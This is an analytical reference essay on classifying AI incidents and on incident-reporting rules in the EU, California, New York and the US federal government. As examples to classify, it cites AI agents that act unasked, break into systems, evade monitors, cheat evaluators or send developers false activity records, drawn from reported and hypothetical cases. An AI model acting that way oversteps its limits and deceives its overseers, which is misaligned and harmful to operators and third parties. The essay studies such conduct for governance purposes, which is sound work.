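Khan and Prithula's worked example raises a further doubt about whether the categories are exclusive. When an automated system reduces students' control over their education, they assign the case to loss of individual control, say that it contributes to cognitive manipulation, and add algorithmic discrimination under certain conditions. This doesn't refute exclusiveness, because one event can cause several harms, but control and manipulation look like two descriptions of the same injury to the same student. Khan and Prithula also report that the taxonomy covers more than 1,500 AI incidents, which is good evidence that it leaves little out but doesn't show whether its categories overlap. Researchers could test for overlap directly by asking several people to mark every category that fits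 each of 100 single harms, then counting how often they marked more than one.

### Exclusive, exhaustive and still informative

According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is an open problem whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Either property is easy to achieve by giving up detail. The categories "involved a person" and "did not involve a person" cover every case without overlap but give a regulator very little information. An "other" category makes any list exhaustive, but most cases can end up in it. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under its "other" category.

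A single list probably can't avoid the conflict, because finer categories create more borderline cases and broader ones hide differences. Several dimensions can avoid much of it, because each can be coarse while the combination is detailed. Each of the seven yes-or-no questions separates incidents into only two groups, but together they can distinguish 128 kinds of incident. Where several answers may apply, as with types of harm, a database can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. A crash can then count as both an injury and a financial loss, while "yes" and "no" remain exclusive and exhaustive for each question.

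Links between dimensions reduce this gain. In the invented table, actor and intent would together provide 1.97 bits if they were independent, but they provide only 1.36. The second question still adds information, so a designer could accept that loss if its answer affects what someone does next.

Some categories will need to change as the technology does, but IBM's experience suggests that comparisons over time can still be possible. Its list of defect types grew from five to eight when the scheme moved from a first trial to larger projects, mainly to cover problems that the first project didn't have, such as those involving programs running at the same time. "Function" and "assignment" kept their meanings, so IBM could still compare those defects in old and new projects.

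## The dimensions proposed so far, and a working set of eight

Researchers who classify AI harms have no stable shared list like IBM's. Four groups have each proposed a set of questions, and the sets overlap a good deal. In each set, at least one answer covers two different things, or the answer to one question determines the answer to another, but the useful parts can still be combined.

### The causes and domains of 1,725 risks

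The largest collection comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. The database held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks when it opened in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Each entry is a risk that somebody described, whether or not it has happened. If ten frameworks mention deepfake fraud, the database can contain ten entries for it. Entry counts therefore reflect what people write about, which may differ from what hurts people most often.

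The repository's causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk. Intent is whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each dimension also has an "other" category. Slattery and colleagues found enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks. The frameworks attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

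The weakest value is "other", which accounts for 21% of the answers about entity. It combines risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting with risks that a framework lists without a clear cause. A driver who stops watching the road because the car usually steers well is an example of the first kind, and the cause is reasonably well understood. An example of the second is "harm to institutions", listed without further explanation.

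The definition of intent is also broad enough to include harm that nobody wanted. Suppose a company expects its hiring software to reject some good candidates, and accepts this because the software saves time. The rejections count as intentional because they are an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge a simpler problem with timing. Companies retrain and update models that are already in use, so "before" and "after" deployment are no longer separate periods.

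A second taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into 24 subdomains, grouped under seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These categories have no common basis. "Malicious actors and misuse" depends on what somebody intended, so a coder who chooses it has already answered the question about intent. Among the subdomains, "environmental harm" is a kind of damage, "governance failure" is a cause, and "lack of transparency or interpretability" is a property of a system. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains aren't mutually exclusive.

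Anyone who combines data from different versions should match the subdomains by name, because their numbers can differ. The journal article numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses these numbers. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, which offers the MIT scheme to its users, still gives the number of subdomains as 23.

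### What counts as harm, and how it comes about

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built while classifying about 100 incidents. The framework requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff hadn't applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The framework excludes this crash because the train's AI had no part in it.

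The framework classifies the remaining cases by whether the harm is tangible, which category it belongs to, and whether it happened. The last criterion separates harm events from near misses and from "issues", which correspond roughly to hazards.

The first two questions aren't independent. In this scheme, injury and financial loss are always tangible and privacy violations are always intangible, so the category of harm determines whether it is tangible. Hoffmann and Frase keep the distinction because people agree more readily about tangible harm. For example, their annotators had to consider a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, and others would say it caused the referee emotional distress.

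Whether harm happened is hard to classify for the same reason. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, they separated events, near misses and issues only for tangible harm. For intangible harm, they judged the distinctions too unclear and the reports not detailed enough. A racist image that a moderator deletes before anyone else sees it could therefore get the same classification as one that a million people see.

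A later CSET report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), instead classifies harms by how they come about. It identifies six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. In the intentional ones, developers design a system to do harm, users misuse a system meant for something else, or attackers compromise a system. In the unintentional ones, the AI fails, the people overseeing it fail, or a working system does damage because of the setting in which it was installed, which Hoffmann calls integration harm.

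Two of Hoffmann's examples show why the last two should be separate categories. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to detect cheating on an English test that immigrants took for UK visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate so high that everyone should have suspected a fault. Human reviewers nonetheless classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Starbucks had a scheduling algorithm that successfully matched shifts to expected customers, but it left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes. A more accurate algorithm would have helped the immigrants, but probably not the Starbucks staff.

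The list's drawback is that each mechanism combines the answers to several questions. "Misuse" means both that a user acted and that the user intended harm. When Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents, 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design, because the reports didn't show whether somebody had built the system to cause harm. With separate questions, an analyst could still record that a person intended harm and mark the acting party as unknown.

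Hoffmann also treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Some online marketplaces have been accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands, which Hoffmann counts as harm by design. A Starbucks algorithm also served the company at other people's expense, but the two cases differ in what the managers wanted. Outsiders can seldom establish what managers wanted, so the default rule probably makes unintentional harm look more common than it is.

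### Whether the system failed or succeeded

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, comes closest to a set of free-standing dimensions. The paper is separate from the account of control by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues. It asks seven questions:

| Dimension | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is the harm an accident or an act of misuse? | Intentional, unintentional |
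| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do want? | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | Humans, AI, combination |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several cause it by interacting? | Single-agent, multi-agent |
| Linearity | Does the harm follow a direct path, or one with feedback and cascades? | Linear, non-linear |
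| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved? | Internalised, externalised |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order, second-order or later |

Competency is the most useful addition. It separates a chatbot that fails at something people want, such as giving a patient the right dose, from one that succeeds at something they don't want, such as giving a poisoner accurate instructions. A more capable model would probably make fewer dosing errors but be more dangerous when helping a poisoner, so a database that records only "chatbot gave harmful medical advice" omits the difference that matters most to a developer.

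Chin applies the questions to six catastrophic risks, including two kinds of loss of control. The sudden kind is single-agent and linear, and the gradual kind is multi-agent and non-linear, so the dimensions separate two failures that share a label.

Other answers are less convincing. Nine of the 42 cells in Chin's summary table are marked "variable", mostly for environmental and geopolitical risk, partly because Chin classifies whole types of risk rather than single events, which would usually have definite answers. Gradual loss of control is "variable" for competency and order in the text, but "competent" and "first-order" in the table. Chin classifies both an attack with a biological weapon and a takeover that ends in human extinction as internalised, meaning that the consequences mostly stay with those directly involved, although the attack's victims had no part in it. None of the six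 risks is classified as "incompetent", so they can't be used to test how well the competency question separates cases.

### Who was hurt in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies incidents by who suffered the harm, as well as by what the harm was and how it arose. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, studied 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They identified 41 harms in 12 categories, 14 failure modes and seven kinds of affected party. The 12 categories include all nine main headings from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), a scheme that volunteers developed for AIAAIC.

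Li and colleagues let an incident have several failure modes. When a lawyer presents invented cases in court, they record both "hallucination", because the system made up the cases, and "improper use", because the lawyer didn't check them. Recording both avoids an argument about which was the real cause, since preventing either would have prevented the harm.

Malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 occurrences. Most of the incidents hurt people or organisations that hadn't used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. By contrast, an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the great majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. News coverage may also contribute, since they admit that journalists probably over-report sensational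 cases such as deepfake impersonations.

The three questions aren't independent in this collection. Political and economic harms affected society as a whole in all but one case. Harms to autonomy, which were mostly impersonations, affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. The failure modes also overlap with other questions, because "malicious use" already includes intent.

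More seriously, the scheme doesn't separate actual from possible harm. If a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the coders imagined the worst case and classified that. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that this was the wrong decision and that she suffered significantly. Their totals therefore include harms that nobody has confirmed. The totals also leave out most slow harms, because both databases define an incident as a single event.

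### Where the broad labels appear

Over-reliance is a risk subdomain in the MIT scheme. The closest category in the Carnegie Mellon scheme is "improper use", which is a failure mode. In Hoffmann's scheme, over-reliance is mostly a mechanism, under failures of human oversight.

An earlier version of the MIT study, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), put 4% of risks under over-reliance, and Li and colleagues found improper use in 23 of their 499 incidents, about 5%. The similarity is a coincidence, because the two categories cover different things. The MIT subdomain includes emotional dependence on a chatbot and the exploitation of a user's trust by criminals. "Improper use" covers only tasks that require professional training or have industry standards, and only when the user fails to review the output properly. Skill loss is hard to place even within the MIT scheme,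 because people who become "cognitively enfeebled" belong to a separate subdomain, loss of human agency and autonomy.

No MIT subdomain is called "loss of control". A loss-of-control case could fall under loss of human agency, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks or an AI pursuing its own goals. The last is also the closest match for misalignment, and it covers conflicts with designers, users and ethical standards but doesn't distinguish between them.

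The schemes also draw on one another. Li and colleagues used the MIT causal taxonomy to think of possible failure modes, and in December 2025 the MIT repository added both their scheme and Chin's to its sources. A category may therefore appear in several schemes because people copied it, so its recurrence is weak evidence that it works.

### A working set of eight

The following set is this reference's own synthesis. Its parts come mostly from the published schemes, but nobody has tested the whole.

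| Dimension | Question | Values | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting party | Who took the step that led to the harm? | Developer, deployer, user, outsider, AI system acting unasked | Hoffmann for the human roles, Slattery and colleagues for including AI |
| Human intent to harm | Did any person want the harm? | Yes, no, unknown | Slattery and colleagues, Hoffmann |
| Competence | Did the AI system fail, or did it work and still do damage? | Failed at its task, succeeded at something unwanted | Chin |
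| Oversight | Could anyone have stopped it, and did they try? | None in place, in place but unused, tried and failed, worked, unknown | Hoffmann for the idea; the values are new |
| Time course | Did the harm come from one event, or accumulate? | Single event, build-up | Chin, adapted from sudden and gradual loss of control |
| Affected party | Who was hurt? | User, non-user, public | Li and colleagues, simplified |
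| Harm type | What kind of damage was it? | Physical, psychological, financial and so on | Hoffmann and Frase, Abercrombie and colleagues |
| Realisation | Did the harm happen? | Harm occurred, near miss, hazard | Hoffmann and Frase |

The acting parties need careful definitions. If an insurance company offers customers a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. An outsider has none of these roles, such as a hacker who attacks the chatbot. An AI system acts unasked when it takes a step that nobody requested, such as buying an item when the user asked only for a price. A system that does an assigned task badly isn't acting unasked, so the analyst has to decide which person or organisation took the decisive step.

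Intent here means that somebody wanted the harm. This is narrower than MIT's "expected outcome", so the company with the hiring software falls under "no". The drawback is that "no" also includes negligence and recklessness, which Hoffmann rightly describes as points on a spectrum. A court would want more detail, but a coder working from two news articles usually couldn't provide it.

The competence dimension is slightly broader here than in Chin's version. Its second value includes any system that works and has an unwanted effect. Chin's two descriptions don't quite cover an accurate polyp detector, for example, which does something doctors want but may cause them to lose skill as they use it.

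The oversight dimension departs most from the sources, because Hoffmann's single category contains failures that need different remedies. The ETS reviewers looked at the flagged tests and still got them wrong, so oversight was tried and failed. Hoffmann also describes NarxCare, software that scores patients for their risk of opioid misuse. Doctors are allowed to disregard the score, but many are afraid of losing their licence if they seem to prescribe too much. If a doctor defers to a doubtful score out of this fear, oversight was in place but unused. More training might have helped the reviewers, but it wouldn't remove the doctors' fear.

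The working set includes time course because the existing data lack it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of individual incidents, acknowledges that its scale can't capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. Some harms happen quickly but have causes that develop slowly. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion of value within half an hour, after years in which traders had come to depend on algorithms. A workable rule is to classify the harm itself and ignore what led up to it, which makes the crash a single event.

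The affected-party dimension has three values instead of the seven that Li and colleagues used. "User" includes organisations that use or deploy a system, "non-user" means identifiable people or organisations outside it, and "public" covers communities and society. A case can have more than one affected party and more than one type of harm. The nine headings from Abercrombie and colleagues are a good starting list for harm type because most of them name something a person or society can lose, such as health, money, reputation or autonomy. "Misinformation", which Li and colleagues added as a category of harm, describes content that may or may not hurt anyone. Realisation applies to every type of harm, including the intangible ones for which CSET's coders stopped recording it.

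Coders can answer "unknown" or "not applicable" on any dimension. The table lists "unknown" only for intent and oversight, because news reports are especially likely to leave those out.

The set leaves out several published dimensions. Tangibility is omitted because harm type already determines it, and timing because almost every reported incident happens after deployment, so it would rarely separate two cases. Chin's polarity and linearity matter for catastrophes, but a coder would need to reconstruct the whole causal path to code them. Leaving out severity is harder to defend, because a regulator needs it to decide what to deal with first. Severity works better as a separate rating than as another category, provided that the scale has a separate level for no harm. The MIT incident tracker doesn't have one, since its lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm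 of the type being rated.

### What the three labels cover

The table compares the labels by the combinations they include. Five dimensions account for most of the differences between labels. The second column gives the acting party, competence, oversight and time course. The fifth dimension, human intent to harm, is "no" in every row except the last. "Wide sense" refers to the definition by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, in which people lose control whenever they can no longer reliably achieve a goal.

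| Failure | Combination | Over-reliance | Loss of control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional acts on a wrong output without checking it | User, failed, unused, single event | Yes | Wide sense | If incompetence counts |
| A user looks for problems but misses one that the system did not flag | User, failed, tried and failed, single event | Yes | Wide sense | If incompetence counts |
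| A doctor loses a skill, or a person becomes dependent on a chatbot | User, succeeded, none in place, build-up | Yes | Wide sense | Usually no |
| A hospital can no longer work without its software | Deployer, succeeded, none in place, build-up | Yes | Wide sense | No |
| Companies replace staff with AI until most people lose their influence | Deployer, succeeded, none in place, build-up | Partly | Yes, if gradual loss counts | No |
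| A software fault in an AI system blacks out a country | Deployer, failed, tried and failed, single event | No | Yes | If incompetence counts |
| An agent does severe damage while its user has stopped checking its work | AI unasked, succeeded, unused, single event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent evades active monitors and does severe damage | AI unasked, succeeded, tried and failed, single event | No | Yes | Yes |
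| An agent cheats and an evaluator stops it | AI unasked, succeeded, worked, single event | No | No | Yes |
| A fraudster clones a voice to steal money | User, succeeded, none in place, single event | No | No | No |

All three labels fit the agent whose user has stopped checking. Three analysts could each correctly file that case under a different label, and a search for any one label would then find only one of their three reports. The next two rows differ from this case only in oversight. When people are watching but the agent evades them, over-reliance no longer applies. When an evaluator stops the agent, only misalignment still applies, because the term describes the system's behaviour whether or not anyone prevents the damage.

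Over-reliance and loss of control overlap most in slow failures that nobody monitors. The case of the hospital and the case of the economy that replaces its workers have the same combination. They differ in the affected party, which is the hospital and its patients in the first case and the public in the second. Skill loss and emotional dependence also share a combination, but they differ mainly in the type of harm.

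None of the three labels fits the fraudster, and malicious use was the most common failure mode in the Carnegie Mellon data, so a database with only these labels would have no good place for a large share of its cases. The labels also don't specify who was hurt, what kind of harm it was or whether it happened, so those dimensions aren't in the table.

### The pairs most likely to be linked

Eight dimensions form 28 pairs, and some of them will fail the tests for independence. The wording creates the strongest links.

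**Acting party and intent.** If a criminal tells an AI agent to defraud people, the acting party is the user, because the agent is doing what somebody asked. An AI system is the acting party only when it acts unasked, and in those cases a person rarely wanted the harm. One exception would be an agent that a criminal sends to rob one bank and that robs a second on its own initiative. Harms by outsiders, by contrast, are mostly intended, because most outsiders who matter in these cases are attackers. Defining intent as any person's wish helps keep it independent of the acting party, but the word "unasked" gives up some of that independence. This seems worthwhile because the police can look for the person who gave an order, while an agent that acted without one is mainly a problem for its developer or deployer.

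**Acting party and competence.** When a system acts unasked, identifying it as the acting party nearly determines how to classify its competence. A system can fail at its task only if somebody gave it one, so an unasked action is naturally classified as success at something unwanted.

**Oversight and realisation.** If oversight worked, the harm usually didn't happen. The exceptions are cases where someone stopped the damage partway, for example by blocking the last three of five fraudulent payments. A coder should apply "worked" to such a case only if the note records what the intervention prevented. For a hazard, there may have been nothing to stop yet, so "not applicable" is often correct.

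**Time course and realisation.** A near miss needs a moment when the harm almost happened. Skill loss and gradual disempowerment have no such moment, so almost no cases will combine build-up with a near miss.

The Carnegie Mellon results already show a link between affected party and harm type. Some of it follows from the definitions, because political harm is harm to the public. The rest may reflect the many deepfakes in the collection studied.

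**Intent and competence.** Deliberate harm usually involves a system that works, and both risks that Chin classifies as intentional are also "competent". Reporting probably exaggerates this link, because deliberate misuse is less likely to make the news when the system fails. For example, someone who hangs up on a fraudster because the cloned voice is unconvincing is unlikely to call a newspaper.

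## Tying each dimension to someone who can act

To help anyone prevent the next incident, a dimension must be governable as well as independent, which means that it passes three tests:

1. Somebody holds evidence that shows which value applies.
2. Each value points to a party responsible for acting.
3. Each value calls for a different remedy.

Chin comes closest to meeting the third test, by pairing the values of each dimension with measures. The measures for intentional harm include checking who the customers are, disrupting malicious use and securing the model, while those for unintentional harm are better accountability and an analysis of what caused the failure. The pairing makes sense because screening customers might keep out a fraudster but would not prevent a nurse's typing error.

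Other pairings are weaker. Chin's tables list no separate measures for "single-agent", "internalised" or "first-order", and only refer to the measures for other values. Capability evaluations appear twice, for competent systems and for risks that come from humans, but they only find problems, which someone still has to fix.

### How the eight dimensions do

Applied to the working set, the tests give mixed results:

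| Dimension | Who holds the evidence | Who should act | Do the remedies differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting party | Developer and deployer, in their logs | The party named, unless an AI system acted unasked | Yes |
| Human intent to harm | Police or the service used, but often nobody | The offender, or whoever ran the system | Yes: screen customers, or analyse the failure |
| Competence | Developer, from tests | Developer or deployer | Yes: repair the system, or restrict it |
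| Oversight | Deployer, in logs and staff records | Deployer | Yes: add a check, get people to use it, or improve it |
| Time course | For a build-up, often nobody | Nobody in particular | Yes: investigate an event, or monitor a rate |
| Affected party | Usually the victim | Nobody in particular | Partly |
| Harm type | Victims, doctors, banks | Sometimes a specialist regulator | Yes |
| Realisation | Victims, but often not the developer | Nobody in particular | Yes: help the victim, or remove the hazard |

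Oversight is the dimension most clearly tied to someone who can act. A deployer can usually find out whether a check existed and whether anyone used it, and has the authority to change the check.

The acting party dimension passes only with an extra rule, because nobody can fine software. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, so it is unclear who is responsible when an agent breaks into a computer by itself. One workable rule is that the developer is responsible for a system in testing and the deployer for a system in use. Governments haven't settled this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as needing clarification.

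Time course, affected party and realisation all fail the second test, and a build-up often fails the first as well. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call such harms "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population and have no clear start. Their example is an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting this as an incident would mean a permanent alert, but leaving it out would mean that nobody ever responds. Gomez and colleagues suggest using the method banks use for fraud, which is to track losses against a baseline and act when they exceed a set tolerance. A regulator could require a chatbot company to track these harms in the same way, which would give a build-up both a source of evidence and a responsible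 party.

### What the law counts

Lawmakers have mostly based their definitions on realisation, harm type and severity. This is understandable, since a death is easier to agree on than a motive, but the company that has to report may not know about the harm. Gomez and colleagues observe that a developer can see that its model helped someone with a biological weapon, while any injuries happen far outside its systems.

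The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized these terms as vague. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report an infrastructure disruption within 2 days, a death within 10 days and any other serious incident within 15 days. These duties were due to start in August 2026, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

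The EU Code of Practice gives those developers more detail. It is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the Code's serious incidents, which include major cybersecurity breaches, deaths, severe harm to physical or mental health, and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. First reports are due in 2 to 15 days. Loss of control isn't on AI Frontiers' list, but it is one of four kinds of risk that the Code says developers must assess and reduce in advance.

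California's SB 53 does use the phrase as a trigger. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
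- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Of its categories of reportable incident, only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. This is partly because amendments negotiated during bargaining over the bill limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

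New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a law with essentially the same definition and deadline that also takes effect in 2027.

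### One power cut under four rules

Imagine an electricity company that uses an AI agent to balance its network. The agent runs on a large developer's newest model and may not disconnect a district without human approval. One evening it disconnects one anyway. Engineers restore the power after three hours, and nobody is hurt. Assume that all four rules apply to the companies involved, and then change one fact at a time:

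| Version | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Probably not reportable | Probably not | No |
| The agent also sent its developer a false activity record | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, as deception |
| The agent also broke into another company's control system | Disputed | Yes | No |
| The cut permanently disables a water plant | Yes, within 2 days | Yes | Not unless the damage exceeds $1 billion |
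| A patient on a home ventilator dies | Yes, within 10 days | Yes | Yes, if this was a loss of control |

The ruined water plant has the shortest reporting deadline in Europe but probably needs no report in California or New York. The false activity record needs a report in those two states but probably not in Europe. It is unclear whether the American laws require a report of the death, because an ordinary software fault counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others. The companies that must report also differ, since Article 73 applies to the provider of the grid system and the other duties apply to the developer of the model.

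The deception clause applies only when all its conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied them one by one to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived their developer, and that the test wasn't designed to elicit that behaviour. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. The same would be true of a three-hour power cut. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't settle such questions until somebody has investigated, even though reports are supposed to prompt the investigation. Their objection is strong, and it implies that the clause fails the first test of governability.

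California officials said the attack fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable under the EU's AI Act, whereas Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover it. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway, and the office found the report insufficient. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

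### A federal definition without a federal law

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly required companies to report such events at the end of November 2026. The White House had begun to demand reports, though. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

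The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI, responded that companies must disclose incidents and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation but gave no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

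NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, then published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, which is close to "acting unasked" in the working set. If an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, its action counts as instructed. The guidance also defines near misses, which the state laws mostly ignore.

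The invented power cut is a control incident even in its mildest version, if cutting off a district counts as "significant". This definition does better than the legal ones on the first two tests, because the operator can check its own instructions and logs to see whether an agent broke a rule, and can shut the agent down. Its weak point is the word "significant", because the agencies leave a shared scoring system for severity to future work.

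### One vocabulary or several

The power cut supports Sidhu and colleagues' view that governments must eventually reconcile conflicting legal definitions, even if several taxonomies can coexist. A company still repairing a network shouldn't also have to work out which of four definitions the incident meets, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days.

Common terms would also make figures comparable. OpenAI counts users with "risk factors" for a mental health crisis, and Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential". Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can add or compare the counts. Banking regulators could monitor losses against a tolerance only after institutions agreed on categories of loss.

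One objection to a single vocabulary is that its users want different information. A health regulator cares most about injuries, while a security agency wants to hear about deception before anyone is injured. An early standard could also make today's mistakes harder to correct. Arnold and Llerena expect the list of reportable events to change as people learn which ones matter, and want agencies to have the power to revise it.

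Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose separating measurements from the thresholds applied to them. Doctors calculate body mass index from height and weight, then call a patient overweight at 25 and obese at 30. They could move either threshold without measuring anyone again. Regulators could likewise agree on the questions (did anyone die, did the agent break a rule, did it conceal doing so?) and let each law decide which answers require a report. Engin and Hand warn that changing thresholds too often would leave companies unsure of their duties. Legislators would also still have to negotiate reporting deadlines, which shared questions wouldn't settle.

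The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025 with 29 criteria, comes closest to such a list. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident and is meant as a benchmark for all countries and sectors. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. It also covers which groups suffered, with options such as children, businesses and trade unions. The European Commission's template is more open-ended about causes. Whoever reports the incident describes what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving the definitive answer to a later report.

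The OECD's approach makes causes easier to count, but one of its categories, alongside human error and intentional misuse, is "overreliance". That term covers several different failures, and ticking the category doesn't show which one occurred. The lawyer who cites invented cases could fit under both overreliance and human error. A few of the working set's questions would fix this, particularly the one about oversight.

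### When the reporter pays for the label

Under most of these rules, a company classifies its own incident and then bears the consequences. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for breaking the EU's reporting rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine gives companies a reason to report, but a candid report can also help affected users who sue, because it may set out what failed and when the engineers knew about it. Hoefer notes that such details are just as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

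New York's wording gives the company a lot of discretion. According to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer that hasn't decided could therefore argue that the period hasn't started. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the report must also explain why the event qualifies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, conclude that the law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

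Companies can delay reporting incidents without acting in bad faith. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and later apologised for waiting to complete its own investigation first. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University cites research on how corporate routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want.

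The same incentive affects individual dimensions. After a wrong diagnosis, the software company would prefer "user" as the acting party and "in place but unused" for oversight, which blames a doctor. The hospital would prefer "failed at its task". It is harder to shift blame this way when people fill in facts instead of labels. For example, "How many alerts did the doctor receive that day, and how many did she open?" can be answered from the logs, and whoever reads the answer can choose the label.

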